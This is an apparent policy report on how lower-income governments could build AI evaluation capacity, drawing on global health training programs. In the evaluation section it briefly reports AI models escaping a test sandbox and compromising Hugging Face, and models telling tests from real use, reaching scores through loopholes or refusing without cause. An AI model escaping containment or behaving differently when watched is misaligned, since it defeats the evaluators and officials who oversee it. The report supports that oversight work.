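# Building AI Evaluation and Safety Expertise in Lower-Income Countries: Lessons from Global Health

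## What does it take for a government to test and oversee frontier AI?

Governments in lower-income countries (those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income) increasingly have to decide whether an AI model from abroad is safe enough to use. A health ministry may be offered a chatbot that answers nurses' questions in rural clinics. Schools may want the same model as a tutor, and an election commission may worry about what it tells voters. Few of these offices can test a model themselves, so in practice they rely on the developer's word. Many governments lack the technical understanding to police AI and rely on the companies to regulate themselves, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

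Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, most of which are large language models. A developer trains such a model on a vast body of text until it predicts well what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions and work through longer tasks. Nobody writes its behaviour down as rules, so an inspector cannot read the code to learn how the model will answer a question about malaria doses and has to ask it. One model can also serve many purposes, so the system behind a clinic chatbot may also write software and help an intruder break into a network.

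The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says officials face an "evidence dilemma", because rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. It puts AI adoption at over 50 percent of the population in some countries but probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This suggests that many lower-income governments still have most of these decisions ahead of them.

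### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or whether it behaves safely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out the usual procedure in a guide for evaluators outside the AI companies. Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union produced the guide, building on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers tests graded by software, which the Network expects to be among the first that new evaluators run.

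Suppose the health ministry wants to test the clinic chatbot, and its nurses write in Hausa. The team starts by choosing an objective it can measure, such as how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose for a small child when a nurse asks in Hausa, because "is it safe?" is too broad to measure. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises teams with little money to decide, before setting the objective, who will use the result and which result would change their next step. Its advice appears in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

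The team then chooses its tasks. It can write its own questions or use a benchmark, a published set with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheaper, but the best models may all score too high on one for it to distinguish them, or may have seen the questions during training, which inflates their scores. To address this, NIST has launched a program that tests models on data they have not seen, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An English benchmark may also fail to cover the ministry's problem. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed that evaluations should consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards, the measures developers build in to block harmful answers, may work differently depending on where and how people use a system.

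The team then needs a way to reach the model. For a commercial model, it usually pays for access and sends questions over the internet. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the team can download it and run it on its own machines. Either route can give misleading results, because some providers compress a model or limit how much text it can take in, and a team that hosts a model itself may set it up badly. The Network therefore recommends a small first run to check that scores roughly match published ones. Free software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot sends the questions, handles errors and keeps logs. When a test lets a model run code, the team also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. This is a practical need, as PYMNTS notes reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised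 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

Before the real run, evaluators experiment with instructions and settings to find out what the model can do when used well, a step called elicitation. Without it, a test can badly underestimate a model, but a team that tunes its instructions on the same questions it uses for its reported score will overestimate the model. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final score. It lists failing to separate these sets among the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make.

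Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but free-text advice to a nurse is harder to mark. Evaluators often use an LLM judge for this, a second language model that grades the first model's answers against a written scoring guide. The Network asks teams to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. To do this, the ministry has to find and pay clinicians who read Hausa, even if the software is free.

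If the ministry keeps 100 of its 400 questions for the final score and the chatbot answers 80 of them correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 72 to 88 percent, so a rival chatbot that scores 85 percent may be no better. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many final questions. Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the Network recommends several trials per question. NIST has applied a more refined method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The method treats differences in question difficulty as a separate source of uncertainty, and NIST found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely.

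Evaluators then check the score by reading the transcripts for answers where the model misread the question, refused for no good reason, or reached a high score through a loophole. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it once was. The team then writes a report that covers its methods, uncertainties and limits, and presents the main findings in terms a minister can follow. The Network's guide does not help the ministry decide what to conclude, because its scope excludes the interpretation of results. An official has to judge whether 80 percent is good enough for a clinic, which depends on what the nurses would do without the chatbot.

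### What a government needs

Testing is only part of oversight, which is the ability to get information about an AI system, judge it, and require changes. To do this, a government needs skilled people, tools and computing, access to the model, legal authority, and an official who uses the result.

The people needed include engineers and a statistician, as well as a pharmacist and a Hausa-speaking nurse who can recognize a wrong answer. Engineers are the hardest to hire. Britain's institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, The Star reports, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Few ministries anywhere could match even the £145,000 salary.

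Computing costs depend heavily on what is being tested. Asking a model a few hundred short questions about doses costs little. Testing its hacking ability costs much more, because the model may work through a long attack step by step. The British institute has warned that low-budget versions of these tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

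A government can usually get access to a model already on sale by paying for it, but another government can cut off that access. In June 2026 a US export directive cut foreign users off from Anthropic's top models. Helen Toner, a US policy analyst, objected in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that the directive stopped foreign governments from using the models for cyber defence. Access before release depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.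 Access also settles little by itself, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

Legal authority is the power to demand information or impose conditions on a model's use. The British institute, the best-funded testing body in the world, has little of it. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies trained the top models. A health ministry in a lower-income country may be in a stronger position within its own health system, because it can refuse to buy a model.

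A government also needs an official who uses the test results, a post that is easy to overlook, perhaps because it needs no laboratory. Britain has given one person a role in both testing and using the results. The Cabinet Office notice *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also names Leung as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, so worrying results can reach ministers quickly. Test reports that reach nobody with a pending decision may be worth having as research, but they do not protect patients.

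### Three levels of ability

Governments do not all need the same ability, and it helps to separate reading evaluations, testing released models, and testing unreleased ones.

Reading means judging other people's evaluations. An official at this level can ask a vendor which version of the model the testers used, in which languages, on how many questions, and who graded the answers. Any government that buys AI products can use this skill, which takes training and some practice but almost no computing power. One course on frontier AI, which a staff member at the British institute developed with a colleague, has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

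Testing released models means running the procedure above on products that anyone can buy or download. A handful of people can do it, and Kenya has already taken part in joint tests with other Network members. How much such a team can learn about frontier risks depends partly on how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones. On hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. So a team without special access can study abilities that were at the frontier about half a year ago.

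Evaluators test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. This work requires the developer's cooperation, secure premises and weapons experts. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

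The health ministry would not learn what it wants to know from work at this last level. A model can pass every test for weapons knowledge and still give wrong doses in Hausa, and the British institute has no particular reason to check for that. Likewise, a ministry that carefully tests its own chatbot learns nothing about whether the next model will make it easier to attack its hospitals' computers.

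### Who has this ability now

Britain is the clearest case of a government with all three levels. Its AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing worth over £1.5 billion. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the science ministry that then housed it. A new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026, but in October the finance ministry's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute.

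The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, will receive about $10 million this year, The Star reports. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the same article, nearly nine times as much. Funding is a poor indicator of access, though, since most of the leading developers are American companies.

Both bodies are AI safety institutes, the general term for government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them, whatever their official names. They belong to the International Network, which CAISI founded in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, the only African member.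 It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name, which omits "safety", and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British notice presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. NIST describes American participation more bluntly, and the aims it lists include practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

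Kenya is the only lower-middle-income member; the rest are high-income countries and the European Union. India, also lower-middle-income, has formed its own institute but is not a member, and neither is China. Members share methods and experience, but each institute still has to negotiate with each developer for access to unreleased models. More lower-income governments help review the evidence. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. Several of them also have national AI bodies, but advising a panel takes far less capacity than running a laboratory.

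Most lower-income countries lack capacity, meaning the people, equipment, institutions, money and authority to do a task repeatedly without outside direction. Global health programs have spent decades trying to build it under similar conditions. Companies elsewhere had developed the vaccines, HIV drugs and laboratory machines, few local specialists could judge them, and foreign governments and foundations paid for much of the work. Frontier AI differs mainly in how fast it changes, how few companies make it, and how much those companies keep secret about their methods. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of Britain's House of Lords, estimated in Computer Weekly that twelve months now span three generations of frontier models.

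## How did global health programs build scientific capacity, and what did they achieve?

Funders usually speak of scientific capacity in individuals, in institutions and in national systems, and a program can succeed with individuals while changing little else. A biologist who learns to read a virus's genetic code can take that skill anywhere. Her laboratory has its own capacity only if it can keep buying chemicals, repair its machines and train someone else when she leaves. The country benefits when her results reach a health ministry that understands them and has the money and authority to act.

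Bennett, Paina and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of Fogarty International Center research training programs on public health*, describe a "long and perhaps tenuous causal chain" between training a researcher and changing public policy, since trained people may leave research or never try to influence officials. They note that many evaluations cover only the early part of that chain, counting people trained and papers published. *Impact of the Fogarty Training Program on Trainee and Institutional Research Capacity* reports on an HIV and tuberculosis program at a government medical college in Pune, India. Over five years, the program trained 21 of the college's mid-level faculty, 13 of whom started new studies and contributed to 49 published papers. The evaluation went somewhat further than these counts by surveying and interviewing people at the start and the end to see whether the college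 itself had changed. But it compared the college only with its own past, so it cannot show what a similar college would have achieved without the funding. Most research on these programs has the same weakness.

### Training grants from the Fogarty International Center

In the 1980s, some laboratories in lower-income countries had little more than a light microscope, and visiting scientists took samples home to test. The Fogarty International Center, the part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds global health research training, tried to change this for HIV. In 1988, after a mandate from Congress, it started the AIDS International Training and Research Program (AITRP).

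Fogarty paid American universities, which chose trainees together with partner institutions abroad. By the mid-1990s it had 15 active grants at 11 US institutions, and the annual budget had grown from $4.5 million to $10.3 million, according to an expert panel's review for the Fogarty International Center (1996). Trainees travelled to the United States for degrees or shorter laboratory work, but did most of their research in their own countries. Fogarty expected them to go home afterwards and offered "re-entry" grants so that they would have a project to run when they arrived.

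*Celebrating 25 years of research training to combat HIV/AIDS* (Kristiansen, 2012), an article in Fogarty's own newsletter, reported that AITRP had trained more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries by 2012. According to incomplete records, 8 percent earned doctorates, 29 percent earned master's degrees, and 57 percent had short-term or other non-degree training. Fogarty then merged AITRP into a broader HIV training program intended to measure gains in research capacity more directly.

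Some researchers who had run AITRP grants described large effects, though they had good reason to speak well of the grants. Sten Vermund, who worked with Zambian researchers, recalled a program of about $300,000 in 2001 that had grown to $34 million a year by 2011. Christopher Beyrer of Johns Hopkins University visited Malawi and found that the health minister and the heads of the national AIDS and immunization programs had all trained through his university's grant.

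Fogarty had given long-term training to about 135 Ugandans and 82 Kenyans when Bennett and colleagues looked for effects on policy in the two countries. They interviewed 53 people, held focus groups with another 29, and checked whether policy documents cited the trainees' work. Some trainees contributed to research that changed medical practice well beyond their own countries. Studies in Uganda showed that the drug nevirapine could protect babies from catching HIV during birth and breastfeeding. Other work there helped persuade the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2007 to recommend two sputum samples instead of three for diagnosing tuberculosis.

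The trainees often had more influence abroad than at home. WHO's 2010 guideline on HIV drugs for pregnant women had 125 references, and Ugandan trainees had helped write six of them. The three Kenyan national policy documents that the researchers checked cited no trainees. Ugandan trainees took part in the trials showing that male circumcision reduces HIV transmission, yet Uganda's health ministry took about three years to adopt a policy, and countries that had played no part in the research adopted theirs sooner. Some trainees said the ministry lacked people who could use research, and that its staff needed training as much as the trainees did.

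This is one of the more careful evaluations of a training program, but it cannot isolate Fogarty's effect. The researchers chose Kenya and Uganda as "extreme" cases, with unusually long support and many trainees. Most interviewees were researchers, who might overstate their own influence. NIH also spent $42 billion on HIV research at home and abroad between 1982 and 2009, so a newly trained HIV scientist could find funding and colleagues that a specialist in a neglected field could not.

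Fogarty later added a one-year fellowship for young researchers from the United States and lower-income countries. Wolfman, Hayes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,477 former fellows for *Two Decades of Fogarty Training*, and 717 completed the main questionnaire. Sixty percent of respondents named mentoring as the main reason their fellowship had succeeded. Half of the respondents were American, so the finding that 62 percent work in academia provides little information about universities in lower-income countries.

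### Field epidemiology training inside health ministries

Field epidemiologists find out how an outbreak started, who is at risk and what will stop it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began training them on the job in 1951, and Thailand started the first such program outside North America in 1980. In *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs*, Flint, Housen and colleagues (2025) count 98 programs today and more than 20,000 graduates.

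Trainees spend about a quarter of their time in class and the rest working in a public health agency, usually their own health ministry, under a mentor. They analyse disease reports, investigate outbreaks and explain their findings to officials. The full course lasts two years, and many countries also offer shorter courses of 6 to 12 months and of 3 months for district staff. The ministry therefore gets useful work during the training, whatever graduates do afterwards. Between 2009 and 2012, trainees in 57 programs investigated 4,663 outbreaks and assessed 1,255 disease surveillance systems.

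Despite those numbers, the evidence that this improves public health is thin. Flint and colleagues found 16 published evaluations, of which 14 only described a program and its results. Four of the 16 looked at long-term impact. In Kenya, researchers mapped whether districts with more graduates sent in more complete and timely disease reports, but this method cannot rule out other reasons for the pattern. Only one evaluation compared trained staff with an untrained group. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of the Field Epidemiology Training Program-Frontline in Ethiopia* (Kebebew, Takele and colleagues, 2022) tested surveillance officers who had taken the three-month course against others in similar posts. Flint and colleagues list it among the studies that found better skills, but a comparison made after training cannot fully rule out that ministries had sent their strongest staff.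 Programs with poor results may also be less likely to publish an evaluation.

Even these mostly favourable reports described some problems. Senior officials did not always understand what field epidemiologists could do, and underused them. Several programs added a laboratory track and later dropped it. Its graduates had no clear career path, and many moved into public health jobs, so the training helped them but left their laboratories weaker than before.

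### Long-lived research centers

Foreign funders have also paid for whole institutions. Britain's Medical Research Council opened a unit in The Gambia in 1947. A cholera laboratory that started in Dhaka in 1960 became icddr,b, the Bangladeshi center whose researchers helped develop oral rehydration solution, a cheap mix of sugar, salts and water that treats severe diarrhea. In 1989 the Kenya Medical Research Institute (KEMRI) and the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, set up a program in Kilifi on the Kenyan coast. These centers have relied heavily on foreign core funding, which covers salaries and running costs and isn't tied to one project. Because it pays staff between studies, a center can keep a skilled team together and follow the same population for decades.

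Such centers are hard to evaluate, because no one can observe how Kilifi would have developed without the funding. Their discoveries are easy to see, but a famous laboratory may have little effect on the universities and ministries around it.

Long partnerships between universities are a less expensive version of the idea. Makerere University in Uganda and Case Western Reserve University in the United States have worked together since 1988, and Fogarty has funded their training grants continuously since 1989. *Collaborative research to respond to the HIV epidemic* reports that the partnership has trained 104 Ugandan graduates, about three a year. At first, most of the training took place in the United States and covered epidemiology and statistics. Over time the partners moved more of it to Uganda and added laboratory sciences. Three graduates a year are too few to staff a national health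 service, but over three decades they can fill a department with people able to teach the next group.

The Botswana-Harvard AIDS Institute Partnership, in upper-middle-income Botswana, began as a response to HIV. It studied how to prevent mothers from passing the virus to their babies and built a laboratory that tests for and sequences HIV. In 2021, the partnership's work also proved useful outside HIV.

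### Consortia led from Africa

By the 2010s, funders were giving more of their grants directly to African institutions. DELTAS Africa (Developing Excellence in Leadership, Training and Science) was the largest such effort to build research careers and institutions across many fields of health. Wellcome and the British government put $100 million into its first phase, which ran from 2015 until about 2021, according to *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative*. The African Academy of Sciences, the program's first host, awarded grants to 11 consortia spanning 54 institutions. In one consortium, four research institutes and eight universities from six African countries worked with seven universities in richer countries.

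DELTAS paid for research and for young scientists' training, and it also tried to improve how universities manage research, including grant administration. A second phase runs from 2023 to 2026. *How to improve research capacity strengthening efforts* describes how each consortium wrote its own plan for measuring progress under shared headings such as scientific quality and research training. This let each consortium choose measures that suited its work, but it makes the results hard to combine. *Enabling research capacity strengthening within a consortium context* draws on interviews with members of three of the 11 consortia about what had helped them. These interviews can explain how a consortium works but cannot show what the $100 million achieved overall.

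Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) focused on genetics. NIH and Wellcome committed about $176 million to it over roughly a decade from 2011, and it worked in 30 African countries. It set up stores of biological samples and trained people to analyse genetic data. Its researchers found high rates of hypertension in eastern and southern Africa, among other results. One H3Africa project, in Botswana and Uganda, enrolled doctoral students at African universities, and its trainees returned to faculty posts, according to *The Collaborative African Genomics Network (CAfGEN)*.

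Even so, African data still make up less than 1 percent of the material in worldwide studies that link genes to disease, and H3Africa supplied much of that, according to *Bridging the genomic data gap in Africa*. The same paper describes hundreds of Africans who trained in well-equipped laboratories overseas and came home to find few places to use what they had learned. They lacked equipment and jobs, which more fellowships would not have provided.

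### Investment in medical schools

The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI) was a response to a shortage of doctors. PEPFAR, the US government's global AIDS program, had shown that large sums could get HIV treatment to people quickly. *What has the MEPI Program Taught Us?* (Glass, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains that PEPFAR's leaders reasoned African governments would need their own workforce to take over the work. PEPFAR and NIH gave $130 million to 13 medical schools in 12 African countries from September 2010 to August 2015, or about $10 million a school. African staff at the schools led the work, whereas NIH had usually funded research training through American universities.

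The schools aimed to train more and better doctors, do research on local problems and keep graduates in the country. They rewrote courses around what a doctor must be able to do, opened offices to help staff win and manage research grants, and shared what they learned with more than 60 other African medical schools. *The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI)* credits the program with prompting the creation of ten new schools, a doubling of student intake at some existing ones and a threefold rise in postgraduates. Mozambique's Eduardo Mondlane University used its $10.6 million grant to work with two new universities in poorly served regions.

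Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The number of medical schools in sub-Saharan Africa had already risen from 51 in 1980 to 168 by 2009, according to *The Human Resources for Health Program in Rwanda*, a commentary on a separate program. The MEPI record also includes a rise from 5 to 90 percent in the share of students who owned a device that could go online, but phones were getting cheaper everywhere in those years. MEPI's most durable product may be AFREHealth, the association that grew out of the schools' network after the grants ended.

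### Nigeria and Ebola, 2014

Emergencies test scientific capacity in a way that counting graduates cannot. On 20 July 2014, a man seriously ill with Ebola landed in Lagos, a city of 21 million people, after leaving a hospital in Liberia against medical advice. Doctors at a private hospital first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him. The Lagos University Teaching Hospital confirmed the infection. By then he had potentially exposed 72 people. He died on 25 July.

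Nigeria's Ebola outbreak could have been a catastrophe, but it ended with 20 cases and eight deaths (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, 2014). Health workers traced 894 people who might have caught the virus and made about 18,500 visits to check them for fever and other symptoms. One infected person travelled to Port Harcourt and started a second cluster there, but no new case appeared after 31 August. WHO declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October.

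Much of what Nigeria used to respond to Ebola already existed because of polio. In October 2012, the country had set up an emergency center to run its polio campaign, with a single manager in charge and public targets for each team. When Ebola arrived, the government set up a similar center within three days. The polio center's deputy manager took charge and brought polio staff along. At each meeting, staff at the new center listed tasks, each with a responsible person and a due date.

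The field epidemiology program supplied many of the people. Nigeria had launched it in 2008, and it placed about 40 trainees a year in posts around the country. It also helped run a polio corps that had trained 251 Nigerian officers by June 2013, according to *Polio Field Census and Vaccination of Underserved Populations*. In the first week after the diagnosis, CDC brought in 13 of the epidemiology program's trainees, graduates and trainers, and it later helped mobilize 40 physicians the program had trained, according to *Ebola in West Africa*. A core of epidemiologists supervised more than 150 contact tracers. Because the Lagos laboratory could test for Ebola itself, doctors could quickly release patients who did not have the virus.

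The response had serious gaps. Money reached the emergency center slowly, so the Lagos state government and foreign partners paid for the early work. Health workers were reluctant to staff the isolation ward because nobody had trained them to do it safely. Shuaib and colleagues belonged to the agencies that ran the response, so they are not neutral, although the case numbers are hard to dispute.

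Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone suffered a far larger Ebola epidemic than Nigeria. André, Lopez and colleagues (2017), in *Frontline Field Epidemiology Training Programs as a Strategy to Improve Disease Surveillance*, argue that trained local epidemiologists could have detected Ebola earlier in those three countries. CDC acted on that belief in 2015 by launching the three-month course, which had 1,354 graduates in 24 countries by the end of 2016. But Nigeria's task was somewhat easier. Its doctors faced one imported case in a city hospital, when the region already knew about the epidemic, while Guinea's outbreak had started in December 2013, before anyone was looking for it. Nigeria's polio and epidemiology programs clearly made the response faster, but how many lives they saved is uncertain.

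### The detection of Omicron, November 2021

South Africa and Botswana, both upper-middle-income countries, first warned the world of the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. In November 2021, a widely used test in South Africa started to miss one of the virus's genes in a growing share of positive samples. The Alpha variant had caused the same fault, but it was rare in South Africa. Lancet Laboratories, a private diagnostic company, reported the pattern to the National Institute for Communicable Diseases.

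Scientists sequenced eight of the odd samples and found on 19 November that all belonged to a new lineage. They soon detected it in 29 of 32 further samples from Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, according to *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022). *Leveraging South African HIV research to define SARS‐CoV‐2 immunity* reports that the country's sequencing network produced more than 200 genomes within seven days to confirm the finding.

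The Botswana-Harvard laboratory found the variant at almost the same time. Its staff collected samples daily and sequenced a batch every week. On 17 and 18 November they sequenced four samples from foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission and saw an unusual set of mutations. They told the health ministry on 22 November and put the sequences in an international database the next day. WHO named Omicron a variant of concern on 26 November, three days after that first upload.

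The link to earlier investment is easy to trace here. Sikhulile Moyo, who directed the Botswana laboratory, had learned sequencing with the help of Fogarty's HIV training grants. He told Scutti (2022), in *Fogarty Fellow recognized for omicron discovery*, that he started COVID-19 sequencing in Botswana with the same technology he had used for HIV. Shahin Lockman, a colleague at the Botswana-Harvard AIDS Institute Partnership, credited years of training and equipment, saying, "You can't start sequencing overnight." Fogarty and Harvard have reason to like this story because it reflects well on them, but it rests on a named person and a method he carried from one virus to the other, which is better evidence than a survey of graduate satisfaction.

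The laboratory was still small. Britain could sequence more than 500 times as many samples in a day as Botswana, a laboratory head from Botswana said in an interview on Michigan Public (2021). *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* reports that the gaps were larger elsewhere, and that the pandemic exposed how little sequencing infrastructure most of the continent had. Early detection did not contain Omicron, which had reached 87 countries by 16 December. The warning gave other countries time to prepare, but Botswana had no say in how they used that time, and several governments closed their borders to southern Africa within days of the announcement.

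### What the lasting programs had in common

Program length is the success factor with the most consistent support. Fogarty's Kenyan and Ugandan trainees had influence partly because the program had run for more than 20 years, long enough for early graduates to reach senior posts and bring younger ones into policy work. The Makerere and Botswana partnerships fit the same pattern. The evidence is moderate and biased, because researchers mostly study programs that survived. Some long programs may also have achieved little without anyone writing about them.

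The evidence for training people inside a real job is also moderate. Health ministries have copied the field epidemiology model for decades, which suggests that they find it useful, and the Ethiopian comparison also supports this kind of training. David Serwadda, a Makerere researcher, said that ordinary scholarship students came home and asked "Now, what?", while Fogarty's trainees had research under way. He was one of Fogarty's long-standing partners, so his view is only experienced testimony.

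Support for people when they return seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. *From fellows to leaders* reports a 2026 survey of 88 former fellows of a WHO-backed clinical research program. In it, 61 percent said that a re-entry grant had substantially or fully strengthened their ability to do clinical research, while 18 percent said it had not helped at all. A small grant that covers one study is not enough to build a laboratory at a university that lacks one.

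The evidence for training government officials alongside scientists is narrower and comes from interviews in Kenya and Uganda. Officials there who had research training linked the ministry to the university and knew whom to ask. In Uganda, the health ministry originally helped choose Fogarty's trainees, and some people thought the research became less useful after it stopped doing so.

Both emergencies also suggest the value of keeping skills in constant use. Nigeria's polio staff and Botswana's HIV sequencers were already doing their ordinary work, funded from other budgets, when each emergency began. Two successes cannot establish a rule, and a country that had let its skills lapse would not have made the news in the same way. Still, a dormant team probably could not have started either response so quickly.

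Fogarty's short courses come closest to a program that trained many people but left few identifiable results. By 1995 AITRP had taught 28,000 health professionals in 430 courses abroad, compared with about 1,000 scientists who had trained in the United States. The 1996 panel accepted that AITRP and similar programs had given a large group of people basic skills in epidemiology. But nearly all of the lasting effects that Bennett and colleagues later traced came from people with long-term training. The panel advised Fogarty to stop paying for courses that offered only a general introduction to AIDS or a chance to meet colleagues, and to spend more on training that lasted over a year and on grants for people returning home.

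## Did the people who were trained stay?

When Ebola reached Lagos in 2014, Nigeria could call on the epidemiologists it had trained because they still lived in the country and worked for public agencies. Many countries lose the people they train to emigration, which economists call brain drain. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, reports emigration rates of 10 to 50 percent among doctors, scientists and other highly skilled people from many lower-income and smaller countries. A third of the doctors who trained in Ghana have emigrated, and in 2022 Ghana was losing 500 nurses a month. Among people from low-income countries who hold a bachelor's degree, 18 percent live in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

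Some of these figures make the loss of trained people look larger than it is. Batista and colleagues also report that 91 percent of PhD holders born in Ethiopia live abroad, but that count includes people who left as children or earned their doctorates overseas. *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) makes the same point, citing research that found almost half of African-born doctors trained outside their country of birth. Finding out whether a training program's graduates stayed requires tracking those graduates.

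### Where the graduates ended up

In 2002, Fogarty found that about 80 percent of long-term trainees from some of the oldest grants in its AIDS training program, AITRP, had returned home. Njoroge reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 89 percent of master's graduates had returned, against 78 percent of PhDs and 68 percent of postdoctoral trainees. Return rates varied by country, from 31 percent for India to 64 percent for China and 100 percent for Peru and Thailand, but did not seem to depend on time spent abroad. The study covered 187 people from 38 countries, an average of about five per country, so some of the country rates may be based on very few people.

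To encourage trainees to return home, the American universities that held the grants brought them over on temporary visas, chose many of them from partner institutions, and asked them to sign agreements to go back. Some universities also required anyone who did not return to repay the cost of the training. The survey could not separate the effect of these measures from that of choosing people who wanted to go home anyway.

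Fry and Ganguli (2023) found a lower rate in *Return on Returns*. Of 426 African researchers who had long-term AITRP training in the United States between 1988 and 2014, 244 (57 percent) later published from their home country. The true return rate is probably higher, because this count leaves out graduates who went home but stopped publishing, for example to run a ministry department.

In VAX Report's *Keeping talent at home* (2007), a scientist who had stayed in her country despite poor laboratories says, "Quite a lot of people return and then leave again." *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa* reports that 85 percent of graduates from the Ugandan and Zimbabwean programs combined were working in their home countries, but retention differed between the two. In Uganda, 42 of the first 49 graduates were still in the country. Of the 26 people in Zimbabwe's first five cohorts, 11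 were at home, 11 were abroad and four had died. Both countries offered the same kind of training, so the gap probably has more to do with life and work in Zimbabwe than with the course. Every Zimbabwean who enrolled from 2001 onward was still at home, but those graduates had also had less time to leave.

The best retention figures come from programs whose trainees already have a job to go back to. TDR, a tropical disease research program based at WHO, accepts only applicants who have worked for an organization in a lower-income country for at least a year and whose employer has promised in writing to give them the same or an equivalent job afterwards. *Tracking the career development of scientists in low- and middle-income countries* reports that only 4 percent of the former trainees who answered TDR's survey had stayed in a high-income country, though those who had emigrated may have been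 less likely to answer. Fogarty trained existing faculty at the Indian medical college in Pune, and the count of who stayed there doesn't depend on a survey. *Impact of the Fogarty Training Program on Trainee and Institutional Research Capacity* reports that of the 21 people trained, 17 were still at the college, three had moved to other government institutions and one had left.

### Training at home, higher pay and service bonds

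Ghanaian doctors used to go abroad to specialise in obstetrics and seldom came back, so in 1989 two Ghanaian universities started to train them at home. *The public health impact of training physicians to become obstetricians and gynecologists* (Anderson, Obed and colleagues, 2014) found that 83 of the first 85 graduates were treating patients in Ghana. *Obstetric capacity strengthening in Ghana results in wide geographic distribution and retention* (Kekulawala, Samba and colleagues, 2022) reports that 240 of the 245 graduates up to August 2017 had stayed. Of the five who left, three went to the Gambia, one to Liberia and one to the United States. By contrast, between 1993 and 2000, 68 percent of the graduates of Ghana's medical schools left the country, according to *Who Will be There When Women Deliver?* (Klufio, Clinton and colleagues, 2007).

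The contrast somewhat overstates the program's effect. Young doctors who wanted to emigrate had often left before reaching specialist training, so the program drew on people who were already more likely to stay. Kekulawala and colleagues also counted graduates who had died after practising in Ghana as retained, and many others had qualified only a year or two before the count. Still, the selection effect would have to be very large to explain a loss of only five people in 28 years.

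Earlier research on the program found that graduates stayed because they could train at home, make a living there and remain near their families. They could also get senior jobs. Ghana opened five new medical schools between 2010 and 2017, and the program's graduates teach in all of them. In *Growth model for international academic medicine partnerships* (Rager, Kekulawala and colleagues, 2023), however, graduates said that anyone who wanted to train in a narrower specialty had to leave Ghana, and one disliked the idea of going to another continent to "be asked to start afresh". Ghana has since been developing courses in those specialties too.

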